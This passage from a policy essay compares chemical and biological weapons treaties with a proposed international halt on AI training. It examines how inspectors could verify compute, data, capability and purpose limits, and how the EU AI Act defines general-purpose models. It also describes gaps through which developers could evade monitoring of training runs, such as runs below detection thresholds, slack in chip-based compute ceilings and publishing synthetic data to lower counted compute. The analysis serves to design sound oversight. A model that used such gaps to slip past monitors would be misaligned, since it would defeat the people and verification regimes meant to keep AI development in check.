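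The lists also limit what routine inspections can find. At Schedule 3 plants and factories making unlisted chemicals, inspectors check the declaration and look mainly for Schedule 1 chemicals, so a factory making a new, unlisted poison might pass. Any member can demand a "challenge inspection" of any site in another member state, declared or not, at 12 hours' notice. According to the UK government's guide, no country had done so.

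### Police use and the Moscow theatre siege

Tear gas is a toxic chemical under Article II of the Chemical Weapons Convention because it temporarily incapacitates people. The treaty lets police use it to control riots but forbids armies to use it as a method of warfare, so whether a canister is legal depends on who uses it and why. The exemption covers "law enforcement including domestic riot control purposes". The word "including" suggests that police may also use toxic chemicals for other kinds of law enforcement, but the article doesn't specify which chemicals.

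In October 2002 Chechen militants took more than 800 people hostage in a Moscow theatre. Russian forces pumped in an aerosol that knocked out almost everyone inside, then stormed the building. Russia's health minister said the aerosol was based on a derivative of fentanyl, a powerful opioid that hospitals use as an anaesthetic. The operation left 129 hostages dead, according to a US State Department statement carried by LatestLY.

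Ending a siege is clearly law enforcement, so the dispute was about whether the type and quantity of the drug fitted that purpose. An anaesthetist adjusts the dose for each patient and watches their breathing, but a gas spreads unevenly through a hall, people react to it differently, and police need it to work within minutes. A dose that is sure to stop a gunman may therefore kill the hostage beside him. The OPCW never ruled on the siege.

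Nineteen years later its members settled the question for future cases. OPCW's *Understanding Regarding the Aerosolised Use of Central Nervous System-Acting Chemicals* (2021) declares such use "inconsistent with law enforcement purposes". The reasoning came from the organisation's scientific advisers, who had found that such drugs can have a very low safety margin as aerosols. Fifty-two countries sponsored the decision, and members passed it by 85 votes to 10 (OPCW, 2021).

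In 2020 Russia had proposed a different procedure, in which members would first define terms such as "law enforcement purposes" and then formally amend the treaty, including Article II (Dando 2020, lecture slides). Clear definitions would have been useful, but a formal amendment fails if a single member votes against it, so Russia could have blocked any wording it disliked. After the vote, Russia's envoy complained that the decision contradicted the Convention and didn't specify which chemicals it banned. He said about 10,000 such substances have uses in farming, medicine and elsewhere (TASS).

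The complaint about substances is weak, because the decision restricts a way of using them. Hospitals can still inject fentanyl, and if a laboratory invents a new sedative next year, the ban on police spraying it will already apply. The complaint about procedure is more serious, because the decision adopts an interpretation of the treaty that ten members didn't agree to, and one of them could claim not to be bound by it.

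### Novichok, illegal before it was listed

Soviet chemists developed the Novichok nerve agents in the last decades of the Cold War. In March 2018, someone used one to poison Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, and his daughter in Salisbury, England. Both survived, but a woman in nearby Amesbury died that summer after exposure to the same substance. Britain blamed Russia, which denied involvement.

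The Novichok agent was on none of the treaty's three schedules, but using it was still a clear breach because poisoning a man is not a permitted purpose. Listing a chemical brings it under the treaty's rules on declaration and verification, as Costanzi Research explains. Until Novichok was listed, a government had no specific duty to declare a laboratory that made small amounts of it.

Inspectors also knew very little about Novichok agents. *Adding Novichok Nerve Agents to the CWC Annex on Chemicals* (Kelle, 2022) says that the OPCW's scientific advisers looked into them in 2011 but couldn't verify any of the published claims. Once the agents were on the list, the OPCW began adding reference data on them to the database its laboratories use to identify samples. Publishing more about the agents was also risky, and delegates repeatedly worried that the debate would help people who wanted to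 make them.

The United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed an addition to Schedule 1 in October 2018, and Russia made a rival proposal six weeks later. The Western proposal described two broad families of molecules, which Kelle estimates contain at least 300 billion possible structures, while the matching parts of Russia's proposal covered seven. Russia and other critics said the Western proposal might include chemicals that weren't very toxic. Members adopted both proposals in November 2019, after Russia dropped one group of chemicals that didn't meet the criteria, and the changes took effect on 7 June 2020 (OPCW (2019)).

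That August, someone poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny with a Novichok-type agent that was still not on the list. Its structure combined features of two of the new entries. Kelle concludes that no list will ever be complete and wants governments to reaffirm the purpose criterion.

The criterion made the Navalny poisoning illegal, but no one was held responsible for it. In October 2021 Britain and 44 other members formally questioned Russia. Russia replied with a long set of documents that, according to Kelle, didn't address the questions. These countries didn't ask for a challenge inspection. Kelle doubts that one would have produced more than circumstantial evidence, and thinks it would have divided the members further.

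### The biological treaty and Biopreparat

The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, has a similar rule but hardly any means of enforcing it. Article I bans biological agents and toxins of types and in quantities that have "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". "Prophylactic" covers work such as making vaccines. The treaty has no lists of banned agents, no production thresholds and no inspectors. A member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where five countries have a veto.

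One of those was the Soviet Union, which helped to write the treaty and then greatly expanded its weapons programme. In the early 1970s it set up Biopreparat, officially a civilian organisation for biotechnology and medicines. Biopreparat did make vaccines and drugs, but many of its tens of thousands of employees, spread across dozens of institutes and factories, worked on turning diseases such as plague and anthrax into weapons.

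At Stepnogorsk, in Kazakhstan, a weapons plant shared a site with a factory that made farming products. Ken Alibek, who ran the plant in the 1980s, later said that in wartime it could have made 300 tonnes of anthrax agent in less than a year. No vaccine programme could justify nearly that much, so the plant would have failed the test in Article I. But nobody had the authority to go there and apply the test.

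Other countries learned about the programme slowly. In 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed infected meat, and some Western scientists found that plausible. Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain in 1989 and described the programme. British and American experts visited four sites in January 1991. They saw chambers for testing aerosols and far more production equipment than peaceful work seemed to need, but their hosts insisted that the research was defensive. President Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed.

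The record partly supports the view that the chemical treaty works because it has inspectors and the biological treaty failed because it has none. With no inspectors to check compliance, the biological treaty's purpose rule did nothing to expose one of the largest weapons programmes of the century, which came to light through an accident and a defector. Chemical inspectors watched governments destroy all of the roughly 72,000 tonnes of chemical weapons they had declared, finishing in 2023.

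But the two treaties differ in too many other ways for the comparison to isolate the effect of inspection. Most of the Soviet biological programme took place before the chemical treaty existed, when the Soviet Union also had an enormous chemical arsenal, so the country was never bound by both treaties at once. An army needs tonnes of nerve agent, and making that much requires a factory and traceable purchases. Anthrax multiplies, so a laboratory can destroy its stock before an inspection and regrow it from a single vial, which makes any limit on quantity much harder to check. Chemical inspections have also failed. Syria joined the treaty in 2013, declared a stockpile and let inspectors remove it, but its air force was still dropping sarin in 2017.

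### The same structure for training runs

A halt on AI training could borrow the chemical treaty's design. The halt's broad rule might prohibit any training run unless the developer intends the model for a permitted purpose and the run's size, data and starting parameters are consistent with that purpose. Inspectors would use lists of training types to decide where to look, but the lists would not define what is forbidden. This is only a sketch, and nobody has tried it.

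| List | Kinds of training it might name | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pre-training a large model on broad text | A fixed ceiling, whatever the purpose |
| 2 | Adapting a general language model to medicine or law | Declaration and inspection from a low FLOP level |
| 3 | Weather, protein and driving models trained from scratch | Declaration and inspection from a higher level |

MIRI's draft treaty already has some of these parts, including size bands and a list of approved methods. It doesn't require an exempt run to be no larger than its purpose requires, and adding the words "types and quantities" would do that. Separate lists would also help people who build domain models. In the chemical treaty, the quantity that triggers inspections is 20 times as large for a Schedule 3 chemical as for a Schedule 2 precursor. If inspections of list 2 runs started at 10²² FLOP, where monitoring begins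 in MIRI's draft, the same ratio would mean that inspections of weather models started at 2 × 10²³ FLOP, and the weather service with a $10,000 training run would no longer need two foreign signatures.

The broad rule would matter more for AI than for chemicals, because the lists would go out of date faster. Adding Novichok to the list took almost 20 months from the first proposal to the change taking effect. If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year, it falls by a factor of about six in that time. The broad rule would cover a new training method during those months, before any list included it. Naming the method might also advertise it, as the delegates feared with Novichok.

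Safety research could become the equivalent of the law-enforcement exemption. Everyone supports it, and a company could cite it to train the model that others fear, in order to study it. The chemical treaty similarly lets countries make nerve agents to test their gas masks, but only in small amounts and at approved sites. A halt could copy those limits, but it would also need a way to settle what the exemption means as cases come up. OPCW's members could do that over Russia's objection, whereas under MIRI's draft either the United States or China could veto the decision.

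### Where the comparison strains

The quantity test works for thiodiglycol because an ink recipe shows how much of it a manufacturer needs, but no formula gives the FLOP needed for a good tumour detector. Smaller trial runs give a rough estimate, and inspectors could reject a request for fifty times that amount. But more computation usually makes a model a little better, so a developer can nearly always give an honest medical reason for a larger run. Before signing an agreement, governments could find out how serious this problem is by giving several panels the plans for real domain models, mixed with some disguised general-purpose ones, and seeing how often the panels agree.

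A model also has far more possible uses than a chemical. Thiodiglycol can become ink or mustard gas, but a tonne made into ink is no longer available for weapons. A language model can answer a doctor's questions and then write malicious software without being used up. The same parameters serve both purposes, so no quantity is right for one and excessive for the other. In this respect models are more like anthrax than nerve gas, because one hidden copy is enough to make more.

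The most basic difference between chemicals and AI models is how much the danger depends on the owner's intentions. A drum of thiodiglycol does nothing until somebody decides to use it, so it makes sense to ask what its owner wants it for. The people who propose a halt on AI training mainly fear systems that nobody can control. If they are right, a company that sincerely wants to cure cancer could still train a catastrophic model.

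The chemical treaty also limits its most dangerous substances when their purpose is peaceful. A country may hold no more than one tonne of Schedule 1 chemicals, even if all of it is for cancer research. The ban on peaceful nuclear explosions went further and applied regardless of purpose. A halt would need a similar ceiling for list 1 that applies whatever the developer's purpose. Its drafters would therefore have to define the training on that list by its FLOP, its data or the model's expected abilities.

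## Which of these tests could an inspector check?

A definition of forbidden training is of little use unless an inspector can tell whether a run fits it. Suppose a biology institute wants to train a protein model with 5 × 10²³ FLOP. The model will have 20 billion parameters and train on about 4.2 trillion tokens, which is three passes through the roughly 7 billion known protein sequences. A thousand H100s could finish the run in about two weeks. Under MIRI's draft treaty, a run of this size is legal but needs approval, and it must take place in a monitored data centre because it uses more than 16 H100s.

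*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides an inspector's job into four parts. She has to establish that the institute did the training it declared, that this training follows the rules, that the data centre isn't also doing undeclared work, and that nobody has a hidden data centre elsewhere. Looking for hidden work is much the same under any test. The choice of test mostly affects how she would show that the declared training follows the rules.

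### Before training: code, files and trial runs

Inspectors see the institute's code, data and FLOP estimate before the run is approved. Scher and colleagues included some protections for the institute in this rule. The institute supervises and logs the inspectors' access to its data, and they can't take data or storage devices out of the building. In return, the technical body can refuse the run solely because the institute didn't show enough. The body also approves in advance a set of small changes that the engineers may make during the run.

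An inspector can check the compute estimate in minutes by reading the number of parameters and tokens from the code and doing the multiplication. She then compares the training methods with the whitelist, which should be quick for a standard design, but she has to decide whether an unfamiliar method is a variant of something on the list. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring developers to divide their code into standard parts, such as one that measures the error and one that updates the parameters. Inspectors could then spend most of their time on the part that differs from model to model.

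The data test is also easy to apply here. The protein sequences take up about 1.4 terabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard drive, so software can scan every file. Baker and colleagues write that inspectors can also compare the frequency of each token with what is normal for that kind of data, trace random samples back to a public source, or have an AI model read the files. Tracing works well for proteins because most known sequences are in public databases.

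A hospital's written reports would be much harder, since somebody may have to read them. If a share *s* of the records falls outside the permitted field, then

chance that *n* random records include none of them = (1 − *s*)ⁿ

A sample of 300 records has a 0.2 percent chance of missing every record from outside the field if such records make up 2 percent of the data, and a 74 percent chance if they make up 0.1 percent. These figures assume that whoever reads the sample recognises any outside record in it.

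For a capability test, the institute can offer only forecasts, which the inspector can partly check by repeating a trial run a thousandth the size of the full one. Sixteen H100s could do this in less than a day. The trial would help her predict how well the finished model will guess amino acids, but it would be less useful for predicting any ability that the institute never measured.

Under a purpose test, the inspector has to rely on the institute's statement and on the design. The code shows that the model takes in and produces amino acids, and where its parameters come from. Baker and colleagues list one safeguard that would rule out a run that begins from an existing language model, which is to use initial parameters that inspectors can confirm are random.

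### During training: chips, power and network traffic

Once the run starts, the inspector has to check whether the institute is doing what it declared. Article VII of the draft provides for on-site inspectors, tamper-proof cameras and measurements of power, heat and network traffic. If these don't give the technical body enough assurance, the data centre has to switch its chips off.

The simplest evidence is how many chips are running and for how long. At 16-bit precision, an H100 performs at most 9.9 × 10¹⁴ operations per second. Over the 1.25 million seconds of this run, a thousand of them can perform no more than

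1,000 × (9.9 × 10¹⁴) × (1.25 × 10⁶) ≈ 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP

This ceiling doesn't depend on anything the institute says about its model, but it is two and a half times the declared total and slightly above the treaty's limit. Chips never reach their peak speed in practice. Baker and colleagues report that they can run at anywhere from under 1 percent to around 90 percent of it, depending on the work, and that about 50 percent is common in AI training. Assuming 50 percent lowers the ceiling to 6.2 × 10²³ FLOP. That is still 1.2 × 10²³ FLOP more than the declared total, enough to train a language model with 7 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens. Power readings could narrow the gap, but the relation between a chip's power use and the amount of arithmetic it does is complicated.

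Other measurements can show what kind of work a chip is doing. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used nine readings that Nvidia chips already report, such as power, temperature and memory use. Their software distinguished training from other work with 98.2 percent accuracy across nine types of chip, and mistook other work for training about 3 percent of the time. The readings do not show anything about the data or the parameters. They also pass through software that the data centre's owner controls, so inspectors could rely on them only if the hardware prevented tampering.

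Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, avoided that problem by clamping their own current sensor around the power cables of a single H200, a newer Nvidia chip. From five seconds of readings, their software identified whether the chip was training a model, running a finished one or doing something other than AI, with 97 percent accuracy on models it hadn't seen before. Training stands out mainly because the chip updates the model's parameters, which it never does when running a finished model. Both studies found lower detection rates for some disguised training.

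Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, used the same kind of sensor but recorded the permitted work first, then flagged anything that looked different. The method flagged at least 99.9 percent of the five-second windows that contained training, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. It depends on that first recording being complete and honest. If a thousand chips raised false alarms at the same rate as the one chip Kimpson tested, inspectors would get about 114 an hour, and they would need some way to combine the signals before sending anyone to look.

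These methods would help an inspector find undeclared training on chips that are supposed to be running old models. She would learn very little from them about the institute's run, because she already knows it is training. Rahman and Tajdari put image classifiers and language models in the same class, and neither of the other experiments tried to distinguish a protein model from a language model. There may be little difference to detect, since the arithmetic is so similar.

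Network traffic has similar limits. With the algorithms of 2025, chips had to exchange much more data to train a model than to run one, so Scher and colleagues suggest that connecting chips with slow cables could effectively restrict them to running finished models. This wouldn't help with the institute's run, because its chips would need fast connections. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rates the feasibility of monitoring traffic inside a server as medium, but cautions that this traffic may not show whether the chips are training a model or running one, since both benefit from spreading work across chips.

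These methods could also miss smaller forbidden runs. Baker and colleagues designed them for work that occupies thousands of chips for several months. Two thousand H100s running for two months would perform about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, four times the most that MIRI's draft allows. A run could therefore break the limit and still be smaller than anything the methods are designed to detect, particularly in a very large data centre, where a small percentage error in the accounts could hide a lot of computation.

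### Repeating part of the declared work

Article VII also lets the technical body rerun declared work. The inspector picks a random stretch of training between two of the institute's checkpoints, loads the earlier checkpoint and the declared data onto computers she trusts, and reruns that stretch. If the result matches the later checkpoint, the declared code and data probably produced it.

She can repeat a random sample of the run instead of all of it. Suppose the checkpoints divide the run into 1,000 equal stretches and the institute has misreported 50 of them. Sixty random checks would find at least one of the 50 about 95 percent of the time, since 1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.95. Those checks would use 3 × 10²² FLOP, or about nine days on a hundred H100s. The chips introduce small random differences, so repeated runs rarely match exactly, and inspectors have to decide how large a difference to accept.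 Baker and colleagues say that in some experiments these differences were small compared with the signs of cheating, but that researchers have done only limited testing of the methods.

Rerunning is particularly useful for the data test because it shows that the institute trained on the files on its drives, while scanning them before training shows only that they were there. Baker and colleagues aim for inspectors to be able to verify a rule covering 90 percent of a frontier model's training data, but not necessarily one covering 100 percent. A cap of 10²² FLOP on outside data would be only 2 percent of the protein run, which is within the part they don't promise to cover.

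In a newer method, the developer produces the evidence during training. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes a system that writes a signed record at every update, with a compact fingerprint of the parameters and of the data. It also repeats randomly chosen updates to check them. Afterwards, an inspector can ask whether the run used a particular piece of data. The system added at most 19 percent to the training time of a model with 2 billion parameters, the largest they tested. At that rate, the protein run would take less than three extra days, though the institute's model is ten times larger.

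With records like these, an inspector could confirm that the files she scanned were the ones used to train the model. Liu and Sharma designed the system to make machine-learning research easier to trust, and they assume that a developer can't alter the protected program that signs the records. That assumption may be reasonable for researchers competing on a public leaderboard, but a government trying to hide a national AI project would have far more resources to attack the program. Rivals drafting an agreement would have to assume that the other side might try.

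### After training: the model and the people who built it

The technical body can ask for the finished model as well as the checkpoints. Inspectors can test the model's capability in full only at this stage, though test scores can be unreliable. The protein model is fairly easy to test because it accepts only amino acids, so it can't be given tests in English. Inspectors could still look for general abilities with puzzles written in amino acids, as Breslow and colleagues did for the genome model Evo 2 with puzzles written in DNA letters.

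The compute and data tests now depend on the data centre's records, because an inspector can't reliably work out from a model's parameters how large the training run was or everything the model read. An inspector who arrives after the run has finished has to trust whoever kept those records.

A purpose test becomes harder to apply once the model is in use. The institute's model takes up about 40 gigabytes, so it can run on a single H100. Monitoring designed for thousands of chips won't show whether a laboratory is using its copy to study proteins or for something else.

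The draft also lets American and Chinese officials interview researchers and place auditors inside high-risk organisations. It protects whistleblowers, offers them asylum and cancels any contract term that would keep them quiet. Baker and colleagues see such programmes as among the most readily available tools because they need no new technology. Their effectiveness depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are. Large AI projects tend to involve hundreds of employees, but a protein model might need only a small team, so fewer people could report that its real purpose was different from the stated one.

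If a whistleblower reports a hidden run, the draft allows a challenge inspection, with access to the site within 24 hours. But the United States and China must both agree to it, so either could block a visit to its own territory, which neither could do alone under the Chemical Weapons Convention.

### Patient records, trade secrets and military computing

The institute would lose little by opening its files, because most protein sequences are already public. Hospitals with patients' records to protect would lose more, as would some companies. A drug company might have spent years collecting its data, and an inspector who has read its training code can remember a clever method even if no files leave the building. The draft also has the technical body share information about declared runs with the American and Chinese governments, so that each can check the runs itself.

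Military data centres are the hardest case. The draft allows more automated monitoring and fewer visits by foreign inspectors at sensitive sites. Inspectors would therefore see least at the sites that might worry their governments most, as with the safeguards exemption for submarine fuel. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that intelligence agencies and armed forces may not want any monitoring, and that different rules for different sites could make the agreement look unfair.

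One remedy is to have computers do the inspection. Baker and colleagues describe small computing clusters, guarded by both sides, that can take in a lot of information but release only a short answer, such as pass or fail. Another option is confidential computing, in which a chip runs only a program that both sides have approved and signs the result. The UK AI Security Institute has piloted this with Anthropic. But Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities in 2024 across its own and its rival AMD's versions of the technology and related security features, and replacing insecure AI chips could cost more than $100 billion.

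With a purely mathematical proof, an inspector would not need to trust a chip. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) describes research on certifying the statistical properties of a dataset without revealing any examples. This would suit a data test well, because a hospital could prove that 98 percent of its data were scans without showing one to an inspector. According to *OVIG* (2026), cryptographic proofs still take too much computation for routine use in training large models.

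*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) concluded that governments couldn't yet verify rules on data-centre computing, but could after five years of serious effort. Its plan requires special monitoring hardware in data centres and a jointly verified data centre for private checks. Until then, a halt would need either on-site inspectors or idle chips. The 2026 experiments are encouraging, but two of the three tests of chip signals used a single chip.

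The four tests differ a good deal in what they would require the institute to disclose:

| Test | Before training | During training | After training | What the developer reveals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | Repeat the calculation | Ceiling from chips, hours and power | Data centre records only | Size and timing of the run |
| Data | Scan or sample the files | Rerun random stretches | Signed records, if any | The data, unless private checks work |
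| Capability | Forecast from trial runs | Test checkpoints | Test the finished model | Access to the model |
| Purpose | Statement, code and starting parameters | Compare the run with the plan | Interviews and reports of misuse | Research plans and staff |

### A checkable test or a precise one

The compute test is the easiest of the four to check and requires the least disclosure. Scher and colleagues point out that a numerical cap also avoids disputes about what a word in the treaty means. If China says an American run exceeded 10²⁴ FLOP, the two governments can at least compare records, but they may be unable to agree on whether a model is "medical".

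A crude definition can catch more dangerous runs than a precise one if inspectors can confirm more of the violations. Suppose a precise definition covers 95 percent of dangerous runs, but inspectors can confirm only a tenth of the violations, while a cruder one covers 70 percent and inspectors can confirm nine-tenths. The precise definition would lead to action against about 10 percent of dangerous runs, and the crude one against 63 percent. Deterrence would widen the gap, because a developer who expects to get caught may not attempt a prohibited run.

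This argument is weak because the 70 percent won't stay at 70. Once a rule is in force, developers have a reason to look for dangerous capabilities where it doesn't apply, and they can do so legally. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, for example, left out underground nuclear tests because they were hard to detect. The treaty reduced radioactive fallout, but the United States and the Soviet Union kept developing new warheads through underground tests for decades without breaking it. Similarly, if better algorithms kept making small runs more capable, developers could reach dangerous capabilities under a compute limit even with perfect inspections. Baker and colleagues say that whether a technical rule achieves its policy aim needs a separate analysis, however well inspectors can verify compliance.

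How much precision a halt must give up also depends on the field. For the protein run, the data test is nearly as easy to check as the compute test, since inspectors are already on site and software can read every file. The data test also rules out a language model of the same size, which the compute test can't do. For a model that reads doctors' notes, a data test is harder to check and more intrusive.

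A test that inspectors can't fully check is less dangerous in an exemption than in a ban, because they can refuse an exemption whenever they can't confirm the applicant's claim. Weak evidence then mostly harms honest applicants, such as a hospital group whose records nobody yet knows how to check while keeping them private.

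## How do combined tests work, and how do they sort the same training runs?

Each of the four tests misclassifies some training runs that another would classify correctly, so a drafter has good reason to combine them. The European Union already combines tests in its 2024 AI Act, which requires companies offering general-purpose models to keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. The Act doesn't stop anyone from training a model, so a wrong classification has much less serious consequences than it would under a halt, and the EU could accept a fairly rough definition.

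### The European definition

Article 3(63) defines a general-purpose model as one that displays "significant generality", can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks", and can be built into many kinds of product. This is a capability test, but the article contains no list of tasks and no scores.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) provide a test that companies can apply themselves. The Commission, the EU's executive, presumes that a model is general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate language, as text or speech, or make images or video from text. It chose this test after deciding that it couldn't list every task a general-purpose model should be able to do.

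The language condition exists because, according to the guidelines, a model that generates language can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason, and "no other modality confers such a wide range of capabilities". The condition also tests the training data without anyone having to read the training files, since a model that writes fluent English has almost certainly trained on a lot of English.

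The compute figure is typical of a model with a billion parameters trained on a large amount of data, the size at which the Act's preamble says a model should count as general. An earlier draft, the AI Office's *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines to clarify the scope*, set the threshold at 10²² FLOP in April 2025. The Commission raised it tenfold by July because several of the small models behind the first figure came from universities and non-profits, which it considered unrepresentative. It could make this change easily because little depended on where the threshold was. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, a tenfold increase is equivalent to about two years of progress.

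In exceptional cases, a model can meet both conditions and still not be general-purpose because it lacks generality, or miss one and still be general-purpose because it has generality. The European Commission's *General FAQ* calls the criterion "not an absolute rule". The guidelines aren't binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

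### Models that the guidelines leave out

The guidelines work through examples of large models that do one job. Each of these uses 10²⁴ FLOP, ten times the European line and exactly the limit in MIRI's draft:

| What the model does | Meets the compute and output criterion? | General-purpose? |
|---|---|---|
| Transcribes speech | Yes | No, too narrow |
| Reads text aloud | Yes | No, too narrow |
| Raises the resolution of images | Yes | No, too narrow |
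| Writes music from prompts and lyrics | Yes | No, too narrow |
| Plays chess or video games | No | No |
| Models weather or physical systems | No | No |

A weather model falls outside the definition because of its output alone, which takes a minute to check. A transcription model produces text, so its developer has to rely on the exception for narrow models, and applying that exception takes some judgement. The image example is slightly odd because the criterion mentions only images made from text, but the Commission treats a program that sharpens photographs as meeting it.

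The AI Office's draft guidelines suggested that a model trained only on computer code might not count as general-purpose, because coding is a narrow set of tasks. The final guidelines omit this example and specify that "text" includes code. The change hardly matters for a law about documentation, but it would matter a great deal under a halt, because a code-only model is one of the likelier routes to AI that does AI research, and the draft's reasoning would have exempted it as narrow.

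The draft guidelines called benchmarks too immature to serve as reliable criteria, and the final version says only that the Commission may take them into account in future. So although the Act's definition is about capability, the everyday test measures compute and output, and capability is considered when someone claims an exception.

### Modified models and the higher threshold

Most people who adapt a general-purpose model start with one that someone else built. Under the guidelines, they take on a provider's duties only if the adaptation uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. The Commission set the limit as a fraction of the original compute because training a larger model on the same amount of extra data takes more compute. It acknowledges that few adaptations exceed the limit today.

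A halt could not copy this rule, because a third of the roughly 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP used to train DeepSeek-V3 is 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP, eleven times the post-training limit in MIRI's draft. A relative limit would also allow the most additional training on the largest models. The guidelines are stricter for a company that keeps training its own model. They count everything it does after the start of the large pre-training run as part of the same model, even if it gives the later stages a new name.

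The Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP carries "systemic risk", meaning that it could do large-scale harm because it is among the most capable. Its provider must evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. This part of the law works more like a halt would, because it starts before training. Companies should estimate their compute before pre-training and notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that they will exceed the threshold.

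A company can contest the presumption by showing that its model will be weaker than the compute suggests, for example with benchmark scores forecast from smaller runs. It can't argue that its safeguards make a powerful model safe. The duties apply while the Commission considers the argument. The Commission can also designate a general-purpose model below the compute threshold if it is as capable as the most advanced ones.

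The counting rules for this threshold include some of the compute spent on generating training data, which MIRI's draft leaves out. In Europe, if a company has a model write 100 private training examples and keeps the best 10, the compute for all 100 counts. But compute spent on synthetic data that anyone can download doesn't count, so a company could lower its total by publishing the data. The compute used to train the teacher model in distillation doesn't count either.

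Estimates may be off by 30 percent, so a company that reported 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP might have used 1.17 × 10²⁵, which is over the threshold. That error is tolerable when crossing the threshold triggers a safety evaluation, but a treaty that banned runs above 10²⁴ FLOP would need either more accurate estimates or a margin below the limit.

### Changes and disputes in 2026

The Commission gained the power to fine providers on 2 August 2026, as Euronews reported that day in *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026). A few weeks earlier, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) had amended the Act to simplify it. The regulation postponed other parts of the Act but left Article 3(63) and the articles on systemic risk unchanged. The Commission has not yet asked for technical standards on general-purpose models, according to the October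 2026 update of the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025).

Other countries use different definitions. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found only eight definitions of "general-purpose AI", compared with 27 of "generative AI". South Korea's compute threshold is higher than Europe's 10²⁵ FLOP, so a model between the two is classed as a systemic risk in Europe but falls outside the Korean category. Singapore's definition depends only on whether a system generates content, so it includes small generative tools and excludes a general model that generates nothing. Governments negotiating a halt would therefore start without a shared definition, even among countries that already regulate these models.

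The European definition also excludes models in research or development before they reach the market. This does not necessarily exempt a model that a company keeps for its own staff. The Commission's FAQ counts some internal uses as placing a model on the market, such as use in a process essential to a service for customers, and Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, warns companies against assuming they are exempt. A halt would have to drop the research exclusion entirely, because the models its supporters fear most might never go on sale.

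The sharpest dispute concerns ESM3, a protein model from EvolutionaryScale. A user supplies part of a protein's sequence, structure or function, and the model fills in the rest. It generates no human language, so under the guidelines it isn't general-purpose, and only general-purpose models can be classified as having systemic risk. Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026), in *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk*, call this a blind spot. They divide a biological attack into seven steps, from forming the intention to releasing the agent, and judge that ESM3 could make four of them easier.

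They acknowledge that these judgements are subjective, and other researchers doubt that current biological models add much to the real danger. Their reading of the law is stronger, because the Act does not specify whether a model can be general within one field, and ESM3 can design proteins, predict their shapes and label their functions. The Act's preamble lists help with weapons development as a systemic risk, but the guidelines exclude models such as ESM3.

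Qureshi and colleagues suggest four remedies. The Commission could interpret "generality" more broadly and designate ESM3, or rewrite the language condition in its guidelines. Legislators could let the Commission designate dangerous models that aren't general-purpose. The EU could also use other laws, such as its export controls.

Their compute figure needs a correction that affects the second remedy. They give 1.07 × 10²⁴ FLOP for the smallest ESM3, which has 1.4 billion parameters and which anyone can download. EvolutionaryScale's *ESM3* attributes just over 10²⁴ FLOP to the version with 98 billion parameters. Training the small model once on all 771 billion tokens would take about 6.5 × 10²¹ FLOP, so it would have needed about 165 passes to reach 1.07 × 10²⁴. The small model probably used less than 10²³ FLOP. If so, deleting the language condition would bring in the large version, which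 the company keeps behind its own safety filters, but miss the small one, which a malicious user could copy.

### Seven training runs

Applying the tests to real models shows how much the choice of test matters. Some developers publish a FLOP total, but most give only the hardware and the training time. The guidelines let companies calculate a total from those figures. The estimates below are calculated the same way, assuming that chips ran at half their peak speed. For models built on a language model, the estimates also include the compute used to train that language model, calculated from its parameter and token counts.

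| Run | Model | Training FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Proteins or DNA | ESM3 (largest version); Evo 2 | 1.07 × 10²⁴; 2.25 × 10²⁴ (developers' figures) |
| Weather | GraphCast | 10²² (estimate) |
| Speech transcription | Whisper large-v3 | 10²² (estimate) |
| Driving | Tesla Autopilot, about 2021 | 4 × 10²² (estimate) |
| Theorem proving | AlphaProof | 10²⁴ (estimate) |
| Robot control | OpenVLA | 10²³ (estimate, including its language model) |
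| Medicine | Meditron-70B | 8.6 × 10²³ (estimate, including its language model) |

Google DeepMind trained GraphCast, its 2023 weather model, for about four weeks on 32 of Google's TPU v4 chips. OpenAI's Whisper turns speech into text, and this version was trained on two passes through 5 million hours of audio. Tesla once said that training a full set of its Autopilot networks took 70,000 chip-hours. It didn't name the chip, so the estimate assumes Nvidia's A100. Tesla's current driving models are probably much larger.

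AlphaProof, also from Google DeepMind, writes mathematical proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Its main phase of reinforcement learning took about 80,000 chip-days, or 9.5 × 10²³ FLOP if the chips were TPU v4s and more if they were newer.

The last two models started from versions of Meta's Llama 2. OpenVLA, from Stanford University and other institutions, takes a camera image and an English instruction and produces movements for a robot arm. Its robot training took about 1.2 × 10²² FLOP, in addition to the 8.4 × 10²² used to train its language model. Meditron, from the Swiss university EPFL, is the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 with further training on 48 billion tokens, 99 percent of them from medical guidelines and papers. That training took 2 × 10²² FLOP, or 2.4 percent of the compute Meta had already used to train the model.

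To compare the tests, each needs a fixed form:

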